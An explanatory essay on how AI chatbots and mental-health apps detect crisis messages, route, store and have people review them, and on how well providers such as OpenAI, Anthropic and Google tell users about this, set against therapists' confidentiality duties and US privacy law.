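# Telling users about monitoring, data sharing and emergency escalation in AI mental-health tools

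## What users of AI mental-health tools may not know

An AI mental-health tool is any AI system that people use for emotional support, whether or not its maker intended that use. People write to these systems about suicide, self-harm and other things they may have told no one else. Software may scan those conversations, the provider's employees may read some of them, the provider may reuse them, and a relative or the police may learn of them. These practices can surprise users even when the provider's published policies describe them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, confirmed that a review team reads conversations in which its software has detected a possible threat, and that it may alert the authorities if the danger is immediate. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* reported that the news rattled users who had believed no human saw their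 chats. This is a press report of users' reactions and does not establish how many people held that belief.

The term "AI mental-health tools" covers four kinds of product. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, answers questions on any subject, and a large technology company or AI developer runs it. A companion app gives the user a persistent character to talk to, as a friend or a romantic partner. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, both from commercial start-ups. A wellness app offers mood diaries, breathing exercises or guided self-help, often with a chatbot built in. Companies sell wellness apps directly to consumers and also through employers and health insurers, a difference that matters in law. On a crisis line that uses AI, a human counsellor, often a volunteer, answers the person in distress, while the software works in the background,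 for instance by moving the most urgent messages to the front of the queue. Charities run many of these lines, including Crisis Text Line in the United States.

Millions of people now turn to general chatbots and wellness apps for unmet mental-health needs, according to the American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025). The advisory cites loneliness, a shortage of clinicians, insurance that many clinicians do not accept, and the low cost of the software. Social Work Today's *AI, Wellness Apps Alone Cannot Solve Mental Health Crisis* notes that people rely on these products for advice and treatment even when the maker intended another use. Saying that a product is not therapy therefore does not settle what its provider owes these users.

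### How a therapist handles confidentiality

Therapists tell clients the limits of confidentiality, meaning the conditions under which a helper will pass on what a person has said. Standard 4.02 of the 2017 APA Ethics Code requires psychologists to discuss the relevant limits and the foreseeable uses of whatever the client reveals. They must do so at the start, unless that is not feasible or would be clinically unwise, and again when circumstances change. Psychologists who work online must also explain the risks to privacy, and a separate standard on informed consent requires language the client can reasonably understand.

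The exceptions are fairly broad. Under standard 4.05, a psychologist may disclose information without consent where the law requires it, or where the law permits it for a valid purpose such as protecting the client or someone else from harm, consulting a colleague, or collecting an unpaid bill. To collect a bill, the psychologist may reveal only the minimum necessary. A revision of the code was still in draft in August 2026, when APA's convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*, listed a session on it.

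The best-known legal exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's 1976 decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*. The parents of a murdered woman sued, alleging that her killer had told a university psychologist of his plan and that nobody had warned her or them. The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean giving a warning or calling the police.

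*Tarasoff* created a duty towards third parties, so it does not cover a patient who threatens only their own life. California had a statute that did cover this case, which the court quoted. Under it, a patient loses the protection of secrecy in court if the therapist reasonably believes the patient is dangerous, to themselves or to others, and disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm.

All of this applies to clinicians, so a software company that ignores standard 4.02 breaks no professional rule. The standard is still a useful benchmark because it comes from people who have had to tell clients in person that some of what they say will not stay confidential.

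### Why US health-privacy law usually does not apply

Many Americans know the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) as the law that keeps medical information private, but whether it applies depends on who holds the information. According to the *Mobile Health Apps Interactive Tool*, a guide for developers from the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), HIPAA rules apply to health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process health data, and "business associates", which are companies that handle health information for any of them. The rules probably don't cover an app from anyone else, even if the information in it first came from a doctor.

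HIPAA coverage can look arbitrary. Mondaq's *There's an App for That Health Information, but Is It HIPAA Covered* describes a developer with two versions of one app. HIPAA covers the version a health plan offers to its members, but not the one consumers download for themselves. The same mood diary could therefore be covered in one version and not in the other. In *Health Care Without the Hospital*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green discusses ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature, and concludes that HIPAA applies in clinical settings but typically not to products sold directly to consumers.

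Health apps that HIPAA doesn't cover are still subject to other laws. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most app developers, and its example is an app that shares health information after telling users, or implying, that it would stay private. The agency's Health Breach Notification Rule covers most health apps outside HIPAA and requires companies to report unauthorised sharing as a breach. Washington and Nevada also have their own laws on consumer health data, which OpenAI acknowledges in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026). Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, therefore somewhat overstates the case when she argues in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that ChatGPT is bound only by its own disclosures and promises, which the company can change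 at any time.

But Geoghegan is right that much depends on the privacy notice. To show that a company deceived users, one has to compare its conduct with something it stated, or at least with an impression it gave. For a consumer chatbot, the privacy notice therefore provides some of the protection that HIPAA provides in a clinic, and a vague notice gives the user less to hold the company to.

### The missing privilege

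Confidentiality is a duty not to tell others what a person has shared, while privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a person keep certain communications out of court even when the other side wants them. Privilege covers conversations with a psychotherapist but generally not conversations with a chatbot.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025 that young people in particular use ChatGPT as a therapist, yet in a lawsuit "we could be required to produce that" (Kumar, 2025, *Not covered under legal privilege*). Quartz quoted him calling this "very screwed up" and asking for the same concept of privacy that people have with a therapist. Two months later, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was pressing policymakers for such protection. He also described exceptions: automated systems would watch for serious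 misuse, and the gravest risks, including threats to someone's life, might go to human reviewers.

A legal privilege would keep a conversation from an opponent in a lawsuit, but it would not stop OpenAI's software from scanning it or OpenAI's staff from reading it. A user who heard that chats had become "privileged" could easily think they were also private from OpenAI.

In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins, who teaches law at American University, opposes any legal privilege for conversations with AI. Robbins finds four elements in every recognised privilege: a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a communication made for the protected purpose, and a public interest large enough to justify losing the evidence. The US Supreme Court accepted the psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* because nearly every state already had one and clinicians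 agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. Chatbots have no licence that can be revoked and owe no professional duty. Robbins warns that a privilege would mainly shield the companies from scrutiny.

This is persuasive as an account of existing doctrine but, as Robbins concedes, less satisfying as an answer to someone who confides in a chatbot because therapy costs too much. He proposes a narrower remedy: statutes that limit how long providers keep sensitive conversations and what else they do with them, emergency disclosure under a judge's oversight, and notices in plain language.

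Courts have so far dealt mostly with legal research, and their rulings differ. In February 2026 the federal judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' working papers covered a defendant's exchanges with an AI tool, according to Goodwin's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, and Pitfalls* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) reads the decision narrowly, noting that a non-lawyer had prepared the documents on his own initiative, with a public tool that disclaimed any expectation of privacy. In June a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and preparation for litigation, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Neither ruling protects a conversation about suicide. The February case also suggests that a notice warning users that a chat is not private may later weaken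 their claim that it was.

### Four questions about one conversation

The question "Is this private?" is too broad to have a useful answer. Nora, a fictional user of a fictional general chatbot, is 29, works nights, and signed up a year ago for help with job applications. At two in the morning she types that she does not want to be alive when her flatmate gets home.

Software scans Nora's message, which contains a crisis signal, meaning anything in a conversation that suggests suicide, self-harm or another emergency. A classifier, a program that scores text for a category such as suicide risk, gives the message a high score. This produces a flag, a mark that the conversation needs a different response or a closer look. Nora then sees a helpline referral, which gives her the number of a crisis line, and nobody else learns anything. If she had been pasting in dialogue from a short story, the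 flag would have been a false alarm, a warning about someone who was not in the danger indicated.

Nora can't tell from the helpline number whether a person can read her conversation. Some providers only send the automated response, while others also have staff or contractors read certain flagged conversations. Nora might not mind a program scoring her words but still feel exposed if a stranger reads them.

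Nora's conversation could reach a research partner or become training material for the next model, whether or not it was flagged. The provider may say that it shares only de-identified data, with names and other identifying details removed. Some risk of re-identification remains, and the FTC cautions that health information can be identifiable even without a name and address. Nora's shift pattern, her flatmate and the quarrel she describes might be enough for a colleague to identify her. The provider also doesn't fully control what it keeps. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) reports that in May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to retain users' ChatGPT queries despite the company's own privacy policies.

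Escalation is any step that takes a crisis beyond the user and the software, including human review. Further steps bring in outsiders. A provider might alert a trusted contact, an adult the user has named in advance to be contacted if there is a serious risk of self-harm. It might also make a police referral, which means reporting to law enforcement on its own initiative. The most drastic step is non-consensual rescue, in which police or an ambulance go to a person at risk who has not agreed to it. Crisis lines call any such dispatch "active rescue". If Nora has named no contact and the provider does not know where she lives, it may have nobody to call. She has no way of knowing that either, and might wait for help that is not coming.

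A parental alert tells a parent or guardian that a linked teenager's account shows signs of danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says these alerts are rare and are sent after trained staff review the case. Parents receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe and cannot read the conversations. Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts and OpenAI could not reach the parents, it would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

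### When the user finds out

Nora could learn the answers at four moments. The first is when she is shown the terms of service, which usually give the fullest account. She accepted them a year ago while thinking about job applications, so her agreement doesn't show that she understood them.

A screen at sign-up would come closer to a therapist's opening conversation, but users may not realize that it applies to them. A new therapy client knows what the sessions are for, whereas Nora had no reason to think that a warning about suicidal messages concerned her.

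The third moment is during the crisis. A short just-in-time notice can appear when it becomes relevant, for example before a reviewer opens her conversation or before an alert goes to her sister. She can still decide what to write next, but this is when she is least able to weigh the notice, and she may close the window. The last moment is afterwards, when the provider could tell her that somebody read the conversation or that it contacted someone. By then she can no longer influence the decision, but she can correct a false alarm, complain, and find out who now knows. Standard 4.02 calls for psychologists to discuss confidentiality at the outset and again as circumstances change, which roughly combines the second and third moments.

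### The dispute over openness

Nora might not have typed the sentence if she had known all this. Therapists raised a similar concern before chatbots existed. In *Tarasoff*, they argued that patients who lack an assurance of secrecy will hold back the disclosures that treatment needs. The Supreme Court of California took this concern seriously. It told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, since patients carry out few of them, and to disclose discreetly when they must. But it held that confidentiality gives way where disclosure is essential to avert danger to others, and it accepted that some warnings would be needless in order to save lives. Psychotherapy continued after the ruling, but that doesn't show how many patients kept quiet because of it.

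Both sides tend to treat the evidence on chatbots with too little care. Von told Altman that he seldom talks to ChatGPT because of the privacy problem, which shows deterrence in only one person. Robbins replies that people already disclose sensitive things to services without any legal privilege, so the gain from more protection is speculative. That may be right, but people may disclose freely because they misunderstand who can see what they write. If so, their candour is weak evidence of what they would do once they knew. An experiment that varies the notice users see would test this more directly.

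When a provider doesn't tell users about monitoring or data sharing, a private-looking window and a sympathetic tone give an impression of confidentiality, even if the terms of service never promise it. If Nora speaks only because of that impression, the provider has obtained her disclosure on false pretences. The defence that silence kept her alive works only when the scanning leads to help she would otherwise have missed. It does not excuse silence about advertising or research, where her safety is not at stake. Even for emergencies, the effect of openness may depend on what users are told. A notice that software looks for signs of danger and offers a helpline may put off far fewer people than a notice that the police may come to the door.

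## Tracing what software does with a crisis conversation

A provider can't disclose a step that nobody has recorded, so work on a notice starts with an inventory of everything the software does with a crisis message like Nora's. This takes some effort in a large company, where different people may train the model, run the classifier and set the deletion schedule. For each step, the inventory should list the input text, the result, where the result is stored and for how long, who can access it, and what the user learns about it.

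### From the message to the helpline banner

The chatbot's reply comes first. The model processes Nora's sentence together with the rest of the conversation, and its training shapes the answer. Claude also has a system prompt, standing instructions that precede every conversation and include guidance on sensitive topics. In tests Anthropic published when Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were among its latest models, both responded appropriately to more than 98% of single messages that showed clear risk. In longer test conversations, the figures fell to 86% for Opus and 78% for Sonnet. These scores measure the quality of the answers, not the accuracy of the separate detection software.

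For a harder test, Anthropic had newer models continue, from the middle, real conversations in which users had described suicidal thoughts or other struggles. Users had shared these conversations anonymously through the feedback button. An inventory can easily miss this path, because a user who gives a thumbs-down to a bad answer about suicide may think of it as a complaint and not as sharing the conversation. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes Google's version. Sending feedback also sends up to the last 24 hours of chats, even if the user has turned off the setting that saves them. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

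While the chatbot is answering, a classifier may be scoring the same text. Claude's classifier is a small AI model that scans active conversations, and according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the helpline banner comes from this separate system, not Claude itself. Under Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm, the classifier should respond to users in danger, and also when someone asks how to help a friend in distress or when a conversation involves fiction with suicide as a major theme.

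OpenAI uses a wider range of tools. Its account of how it deals with violence lists classifiers, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. These tools analyse users' behaviour as well as what they write. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, so an inventory limited to typed messages would leave out spoken conversations. The legal purposes OpenAI gives for this in its European privacy policy include monitoring content for misuse and using data to prevent harm "to you or others". That wording is broad enough to cover suicide detection, but Nora could read it without realising that software scores her messages for suicide risk.

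The helpline banner is the first sign of detection that a user can see. Claude's banner lists services for the user's region, from a directory run by the crisis-support company ThroughLine. Once shown, it does not appear again for about two hours, so the software must keep a record for at least that long that this user triggered it. Gemini shows a one-touch card that offers to connect the user to a hotline by call, text or chat, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*). That also requires some kind of stored record. Such records may be trivial and short-lived, but the provider should know where they are and when they expire.

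Anthropic also tells users that it sends no conversations to the helplines or to Koko, the nonprofit whose safety-planning tool the banner may offer, and that using these resources has no consequences for their account. This is a useful model for other notices, since someone who sees a hotline number may well wonder whether the hotline has already received their conversation.

### Routing to another model

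A provider may also send a sensitive message to a different model than the user chose. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of such a system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder reported that users got no notice of the switch.

Routing means that software has put the message in a sensitive category. It doesn't by itself show the conversation to another person, but the user may notice a sudden change of tone. Telling people only when they ask is weak disclosure, because a user who doesn't know that models can change has no reason to ask.

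The arrangement also changed quickly. By October 2025 OpenAI was sending some of these messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, instead of the reasoning models it had used before. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later withdrew its broader model router for people on the free and Go plans. An inventory therefore needs a date for each entry and a new check when the product changes.

### Safety summaries

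The steps so far mostly concern a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes one that carries information from one conversation into another. OpenAI says a model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT can use these notes when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may extend the method to other areas, such as biology and cyber safety.

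Suppose Nora opens a new chat three weeks after her night-time message and asks a question about a medicine. The question is ordinary on its own, but if ChatGPT has a note about the earlier conversation, it might leave out a dangerous detail and direct her to support. This could plausibly save a life, and it is the best argument for keeping such notes. But if Nora had only pasted in dialogue from a short story, and the note recorded it as her own intention, she might get unusually guarded answers without knowing why.

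OpenAI's tests give some support to the claim that the summaries help. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within long single conversations, the gains were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a reader can't tell how often the model still fails. The tests were also internal and used difficult cases designed to resemble high-risk situations, so they don't measure how often a summary helps a real user.

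OpenAI also evaluated the summaries more than 4,000 times. They scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more to someone in Nora's position. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain a small error or, if the scale starts at 1, that about one in six got the lowest mark and the rest were perfect. OpenAI hasn't published the spread of scores or said who or what assigned them.

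OpenAI says only that it keeps the summaries "for a limited time", which could mean a week or a year. That difference matters considerably to someone deciding what to write. Outside psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context may be relevant and how long the model should take it into account, so the company presumably has rules on all three, but it has not published them.

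It is just as unclear how much control users have over the notes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to view, correct and delete what ChatGPT remembers to personalise its answers. It describes no such controls for safety summaries, and says that turning Memory off does not stop limited use of earlier context for safety. A list of sources may appear under an answer, but it may not show everything that shaped the answer. OpenAI accepts general privacy requests through an online portal, so Nora could ask for a copy of any summary about her, but it is uncertain whether she would get one.

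Safety summaries can also affect temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, these chats may still use information from earlier conversations for safety, even when the user has turned personalisation off. OpenAI doesn't say whether a temporary chat can itself produce a safety summary, or whether deleting a conversation deletes the summary drawn from it. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so users can't assume that a safety summary would be deleted.

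OpenAI has therefore disclosed that the summaries exist, more openly than it had to in a product announcement, but it left out the details a user could act on. A fuller notice would state the maximum storage period, say whether deleting the original chat also deletes the summary, and offer a way to correct mistakes. There may be a good safety reason not to let a person in acute danger delete a summary immediately, but that doesn't explain why she shouldn't be able to read or dispute it later.

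### The review queue and deletion

Some flags put a conversation in a queue for human review. ChatGPT tells the user about this in one situation, when the user has a trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if software flags a conversation for review, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify that contact. If the user doesn't get this message, OpenAI says, nobody will review the conversation or notify the contact.

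This promise is clear, but it applies to an optional feature. OpenAI's general account of data handling lists other reasons authorised staff and contractors may read chats, including to investigate abuse, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Nora has not named a trusted contact, so she can't conclude that nobody is reading her chats just because there is no message.

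TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes a broader warning that Gemini users may see in the app. According to the notice, people review some saved chats to improve Google's AI, and users can stop this for future chats by turning off a setting. Even with the setting off, Google still uses chats to protect its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. Someone who turns it off before writing about suicide could easily believe that no human would read the chat.

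When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the 30-day schedule does not apply if OpenAI has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it longer for security or legal reasons. OpenAI does not say whether a flag for suicide risk counts as a security reason. It may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

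If Nora deletes a Gemini conversation before anyone has reviewed it, her deletion removes it. If a reviewer has already seen it, Google can keep the reviewed copy for up to three years, disconnected from her account. She has no obvious way to know whether it has been reviewed. Google keeps temporary chats, and chats held while activity saving is off, with the account for 72 hours.

Work accounts need a separate entry in the inventory. OpenAI lets administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu accounts decide how long to keep conversations. Eligible Enterprise customers can also retrieve temporary chats for 30 days through the Compliance API, which connects to the employer's record-keeping systems. An employee who chose a temporary chat because the subject was suicide might consider this the most important fact in the inventory.

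### What three providers document

The table compares the public documentation for three general chatbots. "None described" means that the crisis and privacy documents discussed above don't mention the step, though it may still happen.

| Step | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Is the user told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reply | Training to notice earlier signs of risk | Training and a system prompt | Training to encourage people to seek help | The reply is visible, the reasons for it are not |
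| Classifier | Several tools scan content and behaviour | A separate small model scans active conversations | Detects a potential crisis, by a method Google does not explain | In published documents; a banner or card also reveals it |
| Helpline referral | Local crisis resources | Banner, with a gap of about two hours before it can return | One-touch card that stays available | Yes, on screen |
| Routing to another model | Tested in 2025 and since changed | None described | None described | In the 2025 test, only if the user asked |
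| Safety note for later chats | Safety summary, kept for an unspecified "limited time" | None described | None described | In an announcement and help pages |
| Queue for human review | Some flagged chats | None described as a result of a suicide flag | Some chats, including for safety | ChatGPT: a message within the trusted-contact feature; Gemini: a general notice |
| Retention after deletion | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | No period in the crisis protocol | Up to three years for reviewed chats | In help pages and privacy notices |

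Users learn most about the helpline referral, which is hard to miss, and least about the steps that leave a lasting record. To learn about those steps, they generally have to find a help page and know what to look for.

The same rows would work for a companion app or a wellness app. A companion app in California must have an entry under helpline referral, because *CA SB243* bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users to crisis services.

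An inventory should also identify who or what makes each decision. When Google announced its hotline card, the bioethicist Guadalupe Hayes-Mota asked who decides that a user is in crisis and how, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. Answering "our systems" is too vague if one classifier shows the card and another sends conversations to staff.

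### How many flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because so few users show a crisis signal in a given week. If a chatbot has one million weekly users and 0.15% of them show a crisis signal, as OpenAI has estimated for ChatGPT, that is 1,500 people. If the classifier catches 90% of them, the share of its flags that are wrong depends on how often it flags the other 998,500 users.

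| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users correctly flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Users with a crisis signal missed | 150 | 150 |
| Users wrongly flagged | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |

At an error rate of 1%, the classifier flags about seven users with no crisis signal for every one who has one. The rate has to fall to about 0.135% before half the flags are right. These numbers are illustrative and don't use any provider's real error rates. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests in its tests, but that figure describes the model's replies and can't be used as the classifier's error rate.

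The calculation counts each user once a week, but a classifier may score every conversation. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations and a user has 20 in a week, the chance of at least one wrong flag is about 2%, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster among users such as crime novelists and suicide-prevention volunteers, who may trigger the classifier repeatedly. A provider that publishes an error rate should say whether it applies to messages, conversations or people.

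It should also say what counts as an error. Anthropic wants its classifier to respond to fiction about suicide and to people worried about a friend, so the company counts a banner in those conversations as correct even though the user may be in no danger. The proportion of flagged people who are safe could therefore be higher than the table suggests.

The harm a wrong flag can do depends on what the flag triggers. Anthropic says it would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone who could use it. That seems right for a banner, which the user can dismiss, but a wrong flag does more harm when it sends a private conversation to a stranger. It would make sense to set a lower threshold for the banner than for human review, and the inventory should record both thresholds.

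Human review can remove many of the errors, but it requires someone to read the flagged conversations. Suppose reviewers examine all 11,335 users flagged at the 1% error rate, confirm 90% of the real signals, and wrongly confirm 1% of the rest. They would confirm about 1,315 cases, 92% of them correctly, but they would also have read the conversations of nearly 10,000 people who showed no crisis signal.

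A notice that says "if you are in crisis, our staff may read your conversation" would therefore mislead most of the people it affects. The novelist and the volunteer would both assume it didn't apply to them. A more accurate notice would tell every user that software checks for signs of suicide risk, that it makes mistakes, and that a person may read a flagged conversation even when nobody is in danger. The notice also shouldn't promise that the software will detect everyone who needs help, since in this example it misses 150 people a week.

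## Telling users that people may read flagged conversations

In the middle of a long blog post, *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI disclosed that people read some flagged ChatGPT conversations. The post was mainly about users in distress, covering how the chatbot answers suicidal messages, which hotlines it recommends, and why its safeguards can weaken in very long chats. Under a separate heading, OpenAI wrote that when it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team can ban accounts, and if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for users' privacy.

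OpenAI disclosed the practice under a heading that described it accurately. But someone reading about support for people in crisis had little reason to expect news about threat monitoring, and most chatbot users don't read the company's blog.

Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected the angry responses that followed. The novelist John Darnielle mocked the idea that involving the police would help. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes and owe their clients confidentiality. Others predicted that the monitoring would spread beyond threats to other people. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free-speech group, had less sympathy for the critics and called the policy a predictable result of lawsuits and a press campaign that blamed OpenAI for what unwell users did. All of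 these people chose to comment in public, so their views don't show what ordinary users thought.

The prediction about expansion was partly right. Within weeks Altman wrote that OpenAI would contact the authorities about some suicidal users under 18. The company later added parental alerts and trusted contacts, both of which involve staff reading conversations about self-harm. OpenAI announced each of these changes, and adults have to opt in to trusted contacts, unlike the secret forwarding of chats to the US government that one commenter suspected.

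The post also did not say whether OpenAI scans every conversation. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reported that the German news site had asked the company whether it does, including for paying subscribers who have refused to let it train on their chats. OpenAI had not replied when the article appeared.

### From flag to outcome

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 28 April 2026, in its post on community safety. Automated tools first flag activity, and trained staff then assess it in context, because software can detect a worrying signal without establishing what the person meant. OpenAI says these reviewers consider the exchange itself, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. Reviewers may therefore read more than a user expects. If Nora had written that she wanted to hurt her flatmate, a reviewer might also have read about the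 quarrel, her night shifts and anything else she had typed around it.

The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, decide that the user broke the rules, or refer it for in-depth investigation. Only a limited number of cases reach that stage, where staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. A user doesn't have to name a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to treat a threat as credible.

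In most cases where OpenAI takes action, it deals only with the user, usually by banning them. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against enforcement decisions.

OpenAI says that reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These safeguards are sensible, but a user can't tell from this description whether reviewers see her name, whether they can open unrelated chats, or whether the company logs each time somebody looks at a conversation.

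"Trained personnel" could also describe people with different jobs. An event page from OpenAI (2026) introduces members of its Intelligence and Investigations staff who work on foreign influence operations. A user might reasonably expect someone with a different background to read a message about suicide, and the April post doesn't specify the reviewers' professional backgrounds.

### Whether anyone reads a suicidal chat

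OpenAI's documents don't make clear whether a person reads an adult's conversation about suicide if that adult has not named a trusted contact. Nora is in this situation, and many other users probably are too.

When a user has a trusted contact, ChatGPT first warns the user. A small team of specially trained staff then reads the flagged conversation and decides whether to alert the contact, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. Parental alerts also follow a human review.

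For everyone else, the evidence is mixed. In August 2025, OpenAI described human review only for threats to others. Its April 2026 paragraph on self-harm described what the chatbot does, such as showing local crisis services and encouraging the user to call someone, but did not mention reviewers. This would make sense if staff read flagged chats to decide whether to alert somebody, since they would have no reason to read them when there is nobody to alert.

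But OpenAI also wrote in an April post that trained staff assess an account or conversation "when" it is flagged, without limiting this to violence. That wording covers suicide, though OpenAI may not have meant it to, since most of the post is about violence. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a press report from late 2025 that the company was by then searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Software can do this without anyone reading the results.

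OpenAI's general data rules let authorised people read chats for several other purposes. OpenAI also says it may send selected portions of content to outside service providers for safety work and for data annotation, which means labelling or rating examples. But OpenAI doesn't promise in these documents that a person will look at Nora's message. The simple explanation seems likelier, but it is still an inference, and OpenAI could settle the question with one sentence on a help page.

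Even people who advise OpenAI lack some of this information. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a republished investigation by *The Observer*, found that members of OpenAI's expert council on well-being did not know how the company had arrived at its estimate of users showing signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also had not disclosed how it detects delusions in conversations. One member, who asked not to be named, called some things "opaque" and said more information would be welcome.

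### How long a review might take

OpenAI calls its review teams small, but neither of its two main posts on the subject gives the number of reviewers. That number matters because a flag doesn't help anyone until a reviewer gets to it.

OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If 0.15% of them show a crisis signal, that is 1.2 million people a week. A reviewer who needs ten minutes for each conversation and reads for 30 hours a week would get through 180. At that rate, a team of 12 could read 2,160 conversations a week and a team of 60 could read 10,800, enough to cover less than 1% of those people. These team sizes and speeds are assumptions, but no small team could read everything, even if the classifier never made a mistake, so the provider has to send only a small share of cases to staff.

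The queue can still grow if slightly more conversations are selected than the team can review. If 12,000 a week reach the team of 60, it falls behind by 1,200 a week. After six months, about 31,000 conversations are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait nearly three weeks. Sorting by urgency means that reviewers sooner reach the conversations the software ranks highest, but the rest wait longer, including any ranked too low.

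A review that happens three weeks later is too late to rescue someone who wrote that she might not survive the night, although the loss of privacy is the same. That delay is harmless if the reviewer is checking whether a user broke a rule about spam. If a provider tells users "our team reviews concerning conversations" without saying when, they may assume that somebody will look soon.

### Contractors who read for quality

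People may also read a crisis conversation that no classifier has flagged. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and improve the chatbot's answers. Cox saw instruction guides, internal messages and some of the conversations, and distinguished this work from the safety review that OpenAI had announced.

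A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads what the user wrote, which may be a whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several possible replies. According to the guides, answers should be accurate, clear and suitably warm. One aim is to make ChatGPT less inclined to flatter users and agree with them, which is a safety problem for people in distress. The work may well improve the chatbot's replies to people who later write about suicide.

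The dashboard doesn't show usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references. Some tasks also come with a summary of the user's "memories", which can include what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. In Nora's case, such a summary could reveal much of what the filter removed from her message.

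Some users whose chats Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, so they evidently didn't expect anyone else to read it. A person who works with the conversations said of users, "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere" was analysing their chats. WKNO's *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026) brought the subject to public-radio listeners in November.

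Quality review can also turn into safety review. The guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns or contain personal information. A contractor who received Nora's message would be expected to pass it on. But the contractor can't see who wrote it, so escalating it could help Nora only if someone at OpenAI can trace the text back to her account. Otherwise, the escalation may protect the contractor or the dataset without helping her.

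Other companies use human readers too, with different limits. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian account of the same investigation, reports that Anthropic confirmed that people review real conversations to improve its models. Anthropic said it includes only users who have turned on the setting that lets it use their chats for this purpose, and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses.

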